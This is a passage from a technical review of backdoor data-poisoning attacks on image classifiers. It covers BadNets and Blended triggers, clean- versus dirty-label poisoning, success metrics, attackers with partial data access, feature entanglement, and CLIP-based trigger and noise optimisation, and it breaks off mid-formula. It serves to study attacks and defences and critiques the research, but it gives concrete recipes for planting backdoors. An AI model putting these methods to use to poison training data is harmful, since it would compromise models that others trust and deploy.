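# Efficient clean-label and dirty-label backdoor attacks on deep neural networks under realistic constraints

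## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

A backdoor attack compromises a machine-learning model through its training. A model with a backdoor performs about as well as any other on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern or object, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that the attacker chose in advance. For an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, that answer is the target class. An attacker who controls the model can plant a backdoor by tampering with its weights. Data poisoning doesn't require control of the model. The attacker puts some altered examples, called poisoned samples, into the training set, and the victim unknowingly installs the backdoor by training on them with the rest of the data. The attack is plausible because people who train large models collect much of their data from sources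 they cannot check.

The two triggers that researchers still use as standard baselines come from two 2017 papers that assume very different attackers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. The firm is the attacker and may change anything as long as the finished network passes the customer's accuracy test. Gu and colleagues used this freedom in some runs, where they had to adjust the step size and batch size before training converged. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a small number of samples.

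### Altering, training, activating

*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) divides the attack into three steps. In the first, the attacker takes a clean training set of N images x with labels y, picks P of them (P is much smaller than N), and applies a function T(x, t) that adds the trigger t to each one. Every poisoned image has the target class k as its label. In the simplest version, the attacker picks the P images at random from the full training set; later attacks choose them more carefully or work without access to the full set. In the second step, the victim trains a model on the mixture of clean and poisoned images. In the third, after the victim deploys the model, the attacker applies T to a new image and the model classifies it as k.

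"BadNets" now refers to the simplest trigger, a small patch of fixed pixels in a fixed place. Li and colleagues use a patch of 2×2 pixels, while Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, use a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in a corner. Gu and colleagues first used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of images of handwritten digits, after checking that this corner was dark in every clean image. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

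They then moved to photographs of American traffic signs, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, when they put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, though that was one photograph of one sign. In a variant of the attack that sent triggered signs to random wrong classes, they found three groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

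The second standard trigger, Blended, comes from Chen and colleagues. It covers the whole image faintly instead of a corner of it strongly:

x′ = λt + (1 − λ)x

Here t is a picture the same size as x, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly t shows through (Chen and colleagues write α for λ; Li and colleagues fix it at 0.15). Chen and colleagues blended a cartoon or random noise into faces to attack a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With the random pattern and 115 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded on 97% of faces containing the trigger.

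The attacker can use one value of λ for the poisoned samples and another at activation, and the 97% figure was measured with a λ of 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test time. When λ was 0.2 at test time, the same network identified only 54% of triggered faces as the target person, and when it was 0.1, fewer than 2%. A success rate for a blended trigger therefore means little without the trigger strength used at test time.

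### The loss on a mixed training set

Training adjusts the model's parameters Θ to make a loss small, where the loss ℓ measures how far the model's output lies from the label. Turner and colleagues write the ordinary objective as a plain average over all training examples. With N clean samples and P added poisoned ones, the average is

1/(N + P) · [ Σ over clean samples ℓ(f(x; Θ), y) + Σ over poisoned samples ℓ(f(x′; Θ), k) ]

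Poisoned samples therefore make up P/(N + P) of the terms. With N = 50,000 clean images and P = 500 poisoned ones, that is just under 1%.

Li and colleagues print something different. Their first equation averages the loss over the clean samples, averages it separately over the poisoned samples, and adds the two averages. Each group then carries the same weight however small P is, and with the numbers above a single poisoned sample counts a hundred times as much as a single clean one. Taken literally, the equation would make a low poisoning rate look far less of a handicap than it is. It is probably shorthand. A victim who does not know which samples are poisoned cannot average them separately, and Li and colleagues themselves assume an attacker with no access to the model or the details of its training. (Some attackers replace images instead of adding altered copies, in which case the total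 stays at N and the share is P/N. At these rates the difference is negligible.)

Poisoned examples can teach the model a backdoor even when they supply only 1% of the terms in the training loss, or much less, partly because of which examples drive the updates. Turner and colleagues point out that the usual loss functions give most weight in each update to examples that the model currently gets wrong. Suppose a picture of a frog carries a corner patch and the label "bird". As the model gets better at recognising frogs, its error on this picture grows, and so does the picture's effect on the parameters. The model could memorise each such frog separately, but the patch is the same on all of them, so learning that the patch means "bird" removes the error on every one at once.

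### Wrong labels and right ones

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker poisons samples from other classes and relabels them as the target class, for example by adding a patch to a picture of a frog and labeling it "bird". In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples come from the target class and keep their correct label, so the attacker would add the same patch to a picture of a bird and leave the label unchanged.

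The case for the clean-label version is that somebody may look. Turner and colleagues tried a crude check on a training set of 50,000 images with 100 dirty-label poisoned samples among them. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, used it to compute a loss for every image in the suspect set, and went through those with the highest loss by eye. The first 300 or so contained about 20 poisoned samples, and the labels were plainly wrong. A person who finds 20 frogs marked as birds, all with the same odd corner, will suspect something. Merely deleting those 20 would not be enough, though, since in the same authors' reproduction of the dirty-label attack about 75 poisoned samples sufficed and 80 would remain. A bird marked as a bird gives an inspector no such clue, at least if the trigger itself does not catch the eye, and a black-and-white square in the corner of a photograph well might.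 (What automatic detection can do is a separate matter, for the discussion of defences.)

Keeping the correct label makes the backdoor harder to plant. The model can classify the patched bird from its beak and feathers. Once it does, the loss on that picture is small, so training hardly pushes the model to learn the patch. Li and colleagues add that the clean part of the training set also hinders the attacker, because it holds many more birds without any patch, from which the model learns that the bird itself accounts for the label.

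Turner and colleagues tested how well the BadNets attack works when only samples from the target class are poisoned, trying each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Even with 1,250 poisoned samples, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one class. The dirty-label attack needs only about 75 on the same data, and much of the later work on clean-label attacks tries to close this gap. Turner and colleagues' own solution was to make the birds harder to recognise, so that the model had to rely on the patch.

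### Measuring success

Two numbers describe the outcome. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

ASR = (number of test images with y ≠ k for which f(T(x, t); Θ) = k) / (number of test images with y ≠ k)

The formula leaves out images that already belong to the target class, since a bird that the model calls a bird proves nothing about the trigger. Benign accuracy (BA) is the ordinary accuracy on test images without the trigger:

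BA = (number of test images for which f(x; Θ) = y) / (number of test images)

BA is useful only when compared with the accuracy of a model trained on clean data. If the two are close, a victim who tests the model on held-out images won't notice anything wrong.

A small drop in average accuracy can also hide a large drop in one class. In the traffic-sign experiment with a picture of a bomb as the trigger, Gu and colleagues report that average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, which a customer might well accept. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Anyone checking a model for a backdoor therefore has reason to look at BA for each class.

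Some published ASRs depart from the formula. Chen and colleagues count a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, a stricter rule that suits a system for unlocking doors. They also test each poisoned model with wrong triggers, such as a different pair of glasses, to check that only the intended trigger activates the backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs 20 attacks and 32 defences under common conditions, also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still assigns to their true class. ASR and robust accuracy can add up to less than 1, because the model may classify a triggered image of a frog as neither a bird nor a frog, so a defence that lowers ASR does not necessarily restore the correct classification.

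### Four things that "efficient" can mean

Researchers call an attack efficient for at least four reasons: it needs few poisoned samples, requires little knowledge of the victim's data and model, takes little computation to prepare, or makes barely visible changes to the images. Li and colleagues use "poisoning efficiency" only for the number of samples and treat visibility separately, as stealthiness, but others use the term more loosely. The distinction matters because authors often improve one of the four at the expense of another.

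The clearest trade-off is that a less visible trigger needs more poisoned samples. When Turner and colleagues made their corner pattern fainter, with "dog" as the target class, 75 poisoned samples were no longer enough to plant the backdoor, but 300 were. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with faintly blended spectacles. A thin black frame needed about ten times as many poisoned samples as purple sunglasses, which cover more of the face.

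An attacker with more knowledge and computation can also succeed with fewer poisoned samples. Universal adversarial perturbations, one family of triggers, are patterns optimised to push almost any image towards the target class, even in a clean model. Li and colleagues found that such a trigger remains relatively effective when poisoned samples are few. To make it, however, they had to assume access to a clean model trained on the victim's entire training set, which they acknowledge a real attacker in their scenario would not have. A BadNets patch, by contrast, needs no model or optimisation. Turner and colleagues tested an attacker with less knowledge by preparing their poisoned samples with a model that had a different architecture from the victim's and was trained on a different collection of images. The attack was weaker but still worked much better than plain patches on correctly labelled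 images.

Even "a small visible change" has no single measure. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues class the BadNets patch as visible and Blended as invisible, as Chen and colleagues intended Blended to be. Yet two standard measures of image similarity, on which higher scores mean closer to the original, rate BadNets images as closer. On 500 images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Li and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 32 for BadNets and 22 for Blended, and a structural similarity of 0.995 against 0.794. Blended scores lower because it shifts every pixel a little, while the patch, which a person notices first, leaves nearly all of them unchanged.

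### One per cent of what?

Poisoning rates can be confusing because authors divide by different totals. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class, so an attacker who poisons 500 images has poisoned 1% of the training set. In a clean-label attack, all 500 come from the target class, so the attacker has also poisoned 10% of that class.

Papers report the poisoning rate as a share of either the target class or the whole training set, and sometimes one paper uses both. Turner and colleagues use the target class in their main experiments, where 75 poisoned images are 1.5%. In the appendix, where they reproduce the dirty-label attack, they use the whole training set, and 75 images are 0.15%. Li and colleagues also use the whole set, so their rate of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 means 500 images. Comparing 1.5% with 1% directly would wrongly suggest that Turner and colleagues used more poison,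 when they used less than a sixth as much.

A poisoning rate measured over the whole training set can also make a clean-label attack look smaller than it is. Such an attack can poison only images in the target class, which makes up 10% of the training set on CIFAR-10 but only 1% (500 of 50,000 images) on CIFAR-100. The clean-label experiments of Li and colleagues on CIFAR-100 use 500 poisoned samples, a rate of 0.01, and so poison the entire class. Wu and colleagues test rates from 0.1% to 10%, and on CIFAR-10 a clean-label attack at 10% also poisons the entire target class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class, the model relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent, and an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed the attack.

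## What changes when the attacker reaches only part of the data

So far the attacker has been free to pick poisoned samples from anywhere in the victim's training set. Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, object that this is seldom realistic. Earlier attacks, in their account, picture a victim who takes all the data from one provider, and an attacker who can read and alter the lot. A more likely victim owns a small private dataset and adds images from several public sources. The attacker may control one of those sources and never see the others. The authors point to Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on 5 billion pairs of images and texts, and to GPT-3, a language model trained on 45 terabytes of text, as systems whose developers had to crawl many websites. (Evidence from collections of that size is another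 matter. The largest training set in their own experiments has 60,000 images.)

Li and colleagues overstate the objection when they write that all previous attacks assume full access to the training data. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' 2017 paper knew nothing about that data, and Li and colleagues cite Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs only images from the target class. The objection does hold for much of the work on poisoning efficiency, because optimised triggers usually need a proxy model trained on the full training set, and sample-selection methods search that set for the best images to poison. *Diversity Matters* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing varied samples to poison, still assumes the attacker has the whole released training set, though no knowledge of the victim's model. Full access is a reasonable assumption for an attacker who republishes a doctored copy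 of a public dataset, but not for one who supplies only a small part of the training data.

### Three kinds of partial access

Let D be the victim's training set, with N images in C classes, and let D′ be the part that the attacker can reach, with N′ images. The attacker randomly picks the P images to poison from D′ instead of D, and the rest of the attack is unchanged. Beyond D′, the attacker knows only roughly which classes the task involves. Li and colleagues define three constraints by how D′ relates to D.

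In a number-constrained attack, D′ follows the same distribution as D but is smaller (N′ < N). This hardly constrains an attacker who uses a fixed trigger and picks images at random. A random draw from a random part of the dataset is still a random draw from the whole, so as long as N′ is at least P, the poisoned samples follow the same distribution as those of an attacker with full access. The attacker does lose the data needed to train a good proxy model and the chance to search the whole dataset for the best samples.

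In a class-constrained attack, the attacker's data D′ contains only images whose labels lie in a smaller set Y′ ⊂ Y, where Y = {1, …, C} is the full set of labels. For example, a contributor might supply only photographs of frogs. In the extreme case, Y′ contains a single class. The attack is then called dirty-label single-class if Y′ = {c}, where c is not the target class k, and clean-label single-class if Y′ = {k}.

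Clean-label attacks are the class-constrained case in which the attacker can reach only the target class. Turner and colleagues restricted the attacker to that class for a different reason, so that the labels would survive inspection. Both attackers poison the same kind of image, but they may know very different amounts. Li and colleagues point out that several clean-label attacks rely on a proxy model trained on the victim's entire training set, which an attacker with only target-class images cannot train.

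*Wicked Oddities* (2024) studies an attacker who supplies the data for only one class, the target. Even with only 20% of that class on CIFAR-10 (1,000 images), the attack reached an ASR of 68.92% using carefully chosen samples and a fence-like trigger called SIG. The stated poisoning rate of 5% cannot refer to the whole training set, since that would mean 2,500 images, more than the attacker has. As a share of the target class, it would be 250 images.

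In a domain-constrained attack, the training data D spans several domains, and the part the attacker can reach, D′, covers only some of them. A domain here is a distribution of images. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both contain cars, for example, but their photographs differ statistically, so they count as separate domains. Li and colleagues study an extreme version in which all the test images follow the distribution of D \ D′, the clean data outside the attacker's reach, so the attacker has poisoned no images of the kind that will later activate the backdoor.

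These attackers resemble the ones in research on federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines the results. In both settings, the training data come from many sources and the attacker controls only some of them. But according to Li and colleagues, an attacker who has compromised a federated participant also controls the local training process and its settings, can alter the model weights before the participant submits them, and can change tactics from one round to the next. A data-constrained attacker can act only through the images and labels, and gets no feedback. They add that, to their knowledge, backdoor research on federated learning had mostly looked at the number-constrained case and had not explored the other two in any depth.

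### The pilot experiment

Li and colleagues tested three existing triggers: the 2×2 BadNets patch, Blended, and a universal adversarial perturbation. They trained VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs (passes through the training data), with class 0 as the target, and averaged each result over five runs.

In the first series, they varied the number of poisoned samples, P. In the second, they kept P at 1,000, or 2% of the training set, and reduced the number of classes the samples came from, ending with the two single-class cases. In the third, they treated CIFAR-10 as the clean source and ImageNet as the attacker's, and varied the share of poisoned samples that came from CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet, which they call the domain rate. This series used 1,000 poisoned samples for BadNets and Blended but 500 for the universal perturbation, so the heights of those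 curves are not directly comparable.

Attack success fell in all three series as the constraint tightened. The first series provides little evidence about access because it varies P and not N′, so it measures the familiar effect of having fewer poisoned samples. The other two hold P fixed and change only where the samples come from. The paper describes the decline in these two series as severe. Clean-label poisoning did worst, and Blended also did very badly when all the poisoned samples came from a single wrong class.

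The universal perturbation, as mentioned earlier, came from a proxy model trained on all of the victim's data. The researchers included it to show that success falls even with that advantage, and its curves flatter what a data-constrained attacker could achieve by the same method. (Their own remedy replaces the proxy with CLIP, a public model trained on images and text, and is a matter of trigger design.)

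The pilot results are curves, but the same researchers reported exact figures for a smaller test on satellite photographs. They used the UCM dataset, which has 2,100 images in 21 categories of land use, and trained VGG-16 on half of the images with a poisoning rate of 5%, or about 52 images. When the poisoned samples came from all classes, the ASR was 91.6% for BadNets and 79.8% for Blended. When they came from a single class other than the target, it fell to 69.2% and 32.9%. These conditions are rather extreme, since the training set has only about 50 images per class and a single-class attack of this size uses practically the whole class.

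### Feature entanglement

Li and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call feature entanglement. A poisoned picture of a frog contains both a frog and a trigger. The attacker wants the trigger alone to determine the model's prediction, but a network uses whatever features help reduce its loss, so it may rely on both.

A backdoored model learns the trigger together with the ordinary content of the poisoned images. This doesn't weaken the attack if the ordinary content stays the same at test time. In a number-constrained attack, the trigger appears on frogs, trucks and ships during training, and on other frogs, trucks and ships at test time. But if every poisoned sample was a frog, a triggered truck supplies only part of what the model learned to respond to. The paper describes this as a mismatch between training, which activates the ordinary and trigger features together, and testing,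 when only the trigger features are present.

The first of three supporting observations is that BadNets and Blended perform about equally well when the attacker is unconstrained, but BadNets does much better under constraints. The authors' explanation is that the Blended trigger is itself a photograph, so its features resemble the ordinary content of the images and the network has more trouble telling the two apart.

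A simpler explanation is that Blended, at a strength of 0.15, is the weaker signal. Two of the paper's results suggest this. Blended also lost the most in the first series of the pilot, where poisoned and test images have the same kinds of content and entanglement should not hurt the attack. On the satellite images, it was already 12 points behind BadNets before anyone restricted the classes. The restriction widened the gap to 36 points, as we would expect from entanglement, but a weak trigger might suffer more from any added difficulty. A fair test would take two triggers that succeed equally often across a range of poison counts, one that looks like a photograph and one that doesn't, and then restrict the classes.

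### Competition and dependence

The second observation is that, with 1,000 poisoned samples each on CIFAR-10, the number-constrained attack succeeded most often, followed by the dirty-label single-class attack and then the clean-label one. The dirty-label attack did worse than the number-constrained one because of the mismatch in content. Li and colleagues add that the clean-label attack did worse still because the ordinary content competes with the trigger.

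In their example, the target class is "fish", and the model can classify a triggered fish correctly without learning the trigger, as with the patched birds described earlier. In a dirty-label attack that uses frogs, the clean frogs are labeled "frog" and the triggered ones are labeled "fish". Frog features cannot explain this difference, so the model has to find another feature that does, such as the trigger.

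A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Let s be the model's score for the target class and p the probability it assigns to that class. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to s is p − 1, so a training step pushes s up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose s is the sum of a part from the content and a part from the trigger. If the model already recognises a triggered fish with p = 0.99, the push on the trigger's part is 0.01. For a triggered frog labelled "fish" with p = 0.05, the push is 0.95, which is 95 times as strong. Real networks don't combine content and trigger this simply, but the imbalance is similar in kind.

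The paper even claims that in the dirty-label case the frog content does not affect the learning of the trigger. This is hard to reconcile with its explanation that the same attack does badly on trucks because of the frog content. The two claims are compatible only if "entanglement" covers two different problems. In the first, competition, the content explains the label, so the model barely learns the trigger. In the second, dependence, the model learns the trigger well enough but responds to it only when a frog is present. Making the content harder to recognise, as Turner and colleagues did, reduces competition. To reduce dependence, an attacker would instead want poisoned samples with more varied content.

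In the extreme case of this dependence, the backdoor sends inputs from only one class to the target class. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, calls this a source-specific backdoor. Attackers sometimes want this, but an attacker who can poison only frog images may create it by accident, because the training data fit "trigger means fish" and "frog with trigger means fish" equally well.

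An overall ASR doesn't show which of the two rules the model has learned, but a high enough ASR can rule out a backdoor that works only on the source class. CIFAR-10 has nine classes besides the target, so a backdoor that worked only on frogs would score at most about 11%. On the satellite images, the source class makes up about one in twenty of the test images used to compute the ASR. Even if Blended succeeded on all of them, it must also have succeeded on about 29% of the images from other classes to reach 32.9%. For BadNets, the same calculation gives about 68%. Neither trigger therefore worked only on its source class, and a separate success rate for each class would show how much each trigger depended on it.

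The same arithmetic complicates the comparison between the two single-class attacks. The dirty-label attack's ASR includes triggered test images of frogs, whose content matches the poisoned samples, while the clean-label attack's ASR includes no matching images because it leaves out the target class. This difference alone could account for up to 11 points of the gap on CIFAR-10. Competition probably explains most of the rest, since plain triggers on correctly labelled images also did poorly in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

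### What activation maps can show

For their third observation, Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map over an image to indicate which regions mattered for the model's answer, on a model with a BadNets backdoor trained on CIFAR-100. The maps differed a good deal between images that carried the same trigger. If the model relied only on the patch, one would expect every map to highlight the same corner, so Li and colleagues take the variation as compelling evidence that ordinary content contributes to the decision.

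Grad-CAM is too coarse to support that conclusion. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, that each record where a pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which is the average of the class score's gradient over all positions in the map, as *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) explains. It then adds up the weighted maps and stretches the result to the size of the image. The later layers may use one part of a feature map and ignore another, and averaging the gradient loses that distinction.

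Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed that Grad-CAM can mislead by highlighting parts of an image that have no effect on the network's output. They built a variant of VGG-16 with certain weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not influence the output. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs, with the right answer among its top five 87% of the time, yet Grad-CAM highlighted areas in those rows. For a simpler network, they also proved that this happens on average before any training, wherever the excluded part of the image contains some activity.

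The maps do carry some information. Both papers note that Grad-CAM passed an earlier set of sanity checks, which some rival methods failed by producing convincing pictures even for networks with random parameters. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, compared its maps for 2,510 photographs with the effect of covering up patches of each image. The rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the 0.208 of its predecessor, CAM, but still weak support for a claim about what a model relies on.

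Resolution is also a problem. The network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues used reduces an image 224 pixels high to a grid of 14×14 cells. At the same ratio, a 32×32 CIFAR-100 image would leave a 2×2 grid, and a map that coarse barely separates a patch in the corner from the animal next to it. BadNets is also an odd choice for the example, because by the paper's own argument it should show the least entanglement. Comparing maps for BadNets and Blended, or for a number-constrained and a single-class attack, would have been more informative. So would pasting the trigger onto different backgrounds and recording how the score for the target class changes, which would test entanglement directly.

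Other measurements of how far backdoor learning and ordinary learning interfere seem at first to contradict entanglement. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18, another standard network, on CIFAR-10 with several triggers, including BadNets and Blended. The model learned the backdoor within about ten epochs, long before it had finished learning the ordinary task. With BadNets, the ASR had reached 100% when accuracy on clean images was still 71%. In another run, they trained on poisoned data for ten epochs and then on clean data alone for a hundred, and the ASR stayed at 100%. They also measured the angle between the directions in which the backdoor and clean tasks move the parameters. For BadNets it was roughly 70 to 80 degrees, close to a right angle, which means that progress on one task hardly disturbs the other.

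A model that relied heavily on ordinary content to recognise poisoned samples should show more interference than that. But Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker with full control of training. If their poisoned samples came from many classes, as is usual for these attacks, entanglement should not hinder the attacker. They also report that "label-specific" poisoning lowers the angle for patch triggers. If the term has its common meaning, a backdoor tied to one source class, that result supports Li and colleagues, because the two tasks begin to interfere once a single class supplies the poisoned samples.

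A related open question is whether the network represents poisoned samples separately from clean ones. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), earlier work held that the model learns the trigger as a shortcut, so poisoned samples form their own cluster in its internal representation. The paper cites two attacks by Qi and colleagues as counterexamples. How much the network separates the trigger from the content probably depends on the attack.

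### Entanglement or lack of diversity?

An appendix to Li and colleagues' own paper contains the result that is hardest to reconcile with the mismatch argument. On CIFAR-10, with 2% of the training set poisoned, they compared the strictest domain-constrained attack, in which the attacker had no CIFAR-10 images, with the dirty-label single-class attack, in which the attacker had real CIFAR-10 images from only one class. The domain-constrained attack did better in every case they tried, although one would expect the opposite if what matters is how closely the poisoned samples resemble the images at test time. They conclude that the diversity of the poisoned samples is another crucial factor and recommend that attackers take it into account.

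The difference in diversity was probably very large. In their main experiments, they drew the out-of-domain images from the part of ImageNet outside a 50-class subset used elsewhere, which leaves up to 950 classes. (This also departs from their definition of a domain as the same class in a different style of picture, since most of those classes don't exist in CIFAR-10.) So the experiments compare poisoned samples showing hundreds of different things with poisoned samples that all show the same thing.

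Research on attacks with unrestricted data access gives some support for diversity. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023), from the same research group, examined how similar each image remains to its clean original after the trigger is added. Samples with low similarity were inefficient, but the 500 with the highest similarity also did badly. The paper attributes this to their lack of variety, and names similarity and diversity as the two main influences on how many poisoned samples an attack needs.

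The settings in the pilot differ in several ways at once. The table lists them from the most to the least successful.

| Setting | Variety of the poisoned samples | Content like that of the triggered test images? | Content already explains the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-constrained | All classes | Yes | Seldom |
| Domain-constrained (domain rate zero) | Many classes | No | No |
| Dirty-label, single class | One class | For one class only | No |
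| Clean-label | One class | No | Yes |

The first two rows both have varied samples, so the gap between them suggests that a mismatch in content weakens the attack. The gap between the second and third rows suggests that a lack of variety weakens it more, at least on CIFAR-10. The experiment that varied the number of classes cannot separate the two effects, because each class the attacker adds makes the poisoned samples both more varied and more like the test images.

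The explanations based on diversity and entanglement may be compatible, though. When the poisoned pictures show many different things, the trigger is the only feature they all share, so it is the only one that predicts the target label on all of them. If they all show frogs, the model can also rely on frog features. On this view, the attack weakens as the poisoned samples share more features besides the trigger, and the damage shows up at test time, when the inputs lack those features. This would also explain why poisoning with data from another domain works less well, since ImageNet pictures reduced to the size of CIFAR-10 may share a certain look that the model learns along with the trigger.

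But variety could help for a simpler reason. Networks generally recognise a pattern more reliably after training on it against many backgrounds, and the same may be true of a trigger. An attack that uses only frog images would then fail on trucks because the model detects the trigger poorly there, even if it hasn't learned to rely on frog features.

A fairly simple experiment would help determine how much the mismatch itself matters. One could poison samples from eight of the nine non-target classes in CIFAR-10, put the trigger on test images from the ninth, and compare the result with an attack that spreads the same total number of poisoned samples across all nine. Success on the omitted class should drop noticeably if the match in content matters most, but should stay almost as high if variety does.

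## Designing triggers without the victim's data

An attacker who can supply only frog photographs cannot make the poisoned samples more varied, but can still choose the trigger. BadNets and Blended use patterns that a network responds to only after training on them. A universal adversarial perturbation is a faint pattern that can already exploit weaknesses in a classifier trained on clean data, and a single perturbation often works on many different photographs.

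To find such a pattern for target class k, the attacker needs a trained classifier f and a collection of images, and looks for the δ that minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x + δ), k), with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε

The sum runs over the whole collection, so δ has to work across many images rather than depend on the details of any one. The perturbation budget ε keeps δ faint. At 8/255, the usual choice in this work, no pixel changes by more than about 3% of its range.

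The pattern becomes a backdoor trigger when the attacker also adds it to the poisoned samples. Li and colleagues justify this with an argument from earlier work by some of the same researchers, that enlarging a flaw a network already has is easier than implanting a new one. In the simple model used earlier, a universal perturbation's contribution to the target-class score starts above zero, whereas a patch's contribution starts at about zero and training has to build up all of it.

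Two other papers support this account. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that adversarial perturbations made without access to the victim model seldom succeed against a clean network, but succeed far more often once the training set contains samples that carry them. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) computed universal perturbations on clean and backdoored models and found that smaller perturbations were enough to mislead the backdoored ones. They attribute this to a shortcut that the backdoor opens from every class to the target class, which the new perturbation then finds. They used the difference in size to detect backdoors and tested the method on 240 models.

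The classifier f is a problem for a data-constrained attacker because it is normally a proxy trained on the victim's data. A proxy is needed because the victim's own model does not exist yet. Some attacks assume even more access. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), the attacker draws images from the original training set, adds an optimised universal trigger and retrains a finished model on the mixture. With 5% of the new set poisoned, the retraining converged in five epochs.

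A proxy trained on the victim's data may be a help rather than a necessity, though. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (2018) claims success even for an attacker who knows neither the training data nor the model, and reports an ASR above 90% with about 1% of the data poisoned. (The abstract does not tie that figure to the weakest attacker.)

### CLIP as a stand-in

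Li and colleagues replace the proxy with CLIP, a public model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors of the same length. Training brings each picture's vector close to that of its own text, so CLIP can classify images into almost any list of classes without further training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and the predicted class is the one whose caption vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's vector.

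The attacker therefore needs only the names of the victim's classes, which are about all the attacker knows in this scenario. *Wicked Oddities* instead uses public models to choose which samples to poison, and *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP to pick poisoned samples out of a suspect dataset.

For their optimisation, Li and colleagues turn the similarities into scores that add up to 1. If E(x) is the image vector and pᵢ the text vector for class i, the score of class i is

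f_CLIP(x)ᵢ = ⟨E(x), pᵢ⟩ / Σⱼ ⟨E(x), pⱼ⟩

where the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. CLIP normally exaggerates the differences first, by multiplying the similarities by a large constant and applying an exponential. Without that step the scores lie close together even when CLIP has no doubt about the class. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.28 with the right caption and 0.20 with each of nine wrong ones. Its scores are then about 0.135 for the right class and 0.096 for the others.

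This is hardly a problem, because the size of the loss has little effect on the optimiser they use, projected gradient descent. Each step makes every pixel lighter or darker by a fixed amount, whichever lowers the loss, and then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Only the sign of the gradient matters, so dividing the loss by a hundred leaves the step unchanged.

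### Erasing the content of a poisoned image

The first of the three methods is not a trigger. CLIP-based clean feature erasing (CLIP-CFE) prepares an image before the attacker adds a trigger of any kind. It looks for faint noise that leaves CLIP unable to tell which class the picture shows. For an image xᵢ and C classes, the noise δᵢ minimises

‖ f_CLIP(xᵢ + δᵢ) − (1/C, …, 1/C) ‖², with every pixel of δᵢ between −ε and ε

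In a task with four classes, the uniform score is 0.25. If a picture's scores are 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25, they differ from the uniform score by 0.05, −0.05, 0 and 0, and the loss is the sum of the squares of these differences, 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005. If the noise moves the scores to 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, the loss falls to 0.0002.

Only the poisoned training images receive noise, and each gets its own. When the attacker activates the backdoor, the new image carries only the trigger. The noise is meant to reduce feature entanglement by leaving the network less ordinary content to learn from in the poisoned images. Turner and colleagues had already made images harder to recognise, using trained image models instead of CLIP.

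Uniform scores show that the image matches the captions equally well according to CLIP, but they don't guarantee that the noise has erased the image's content for the victim's network. That network learns its own features from its own data, and may still recognise a fish by a texture that the noise left intact. How much of the content disappears for the victim depends on how similar the two networks are, and CLIP was not trained on 32×32-pixel images.

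### Two triggers made with CLIP

CLIP-UAP is the universal perturbation described above with f_CLIP in place of the proxy. The attacker computes a single pattern δ that minimises the total loss between f_CLIP(x + δ) and the target label k over all the images x they can access. Adding δ to these images shifts CLIP's predictions toward k. The attacker has to compute a new pattern for each target class.

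CLIP-based contrastive feature augmentation (CLIP-CFA) avoids this by leaving the target class out of the objective. It uses only the image encoder, so it does not even need the class names. The attacker takes two different clean images, x and x₁, adds the same pattern δ to both, and minimises

− ⟨E(x + δ), E(x₁ + δ)⟩ / ⟨E(x + δ), E(x)⟩

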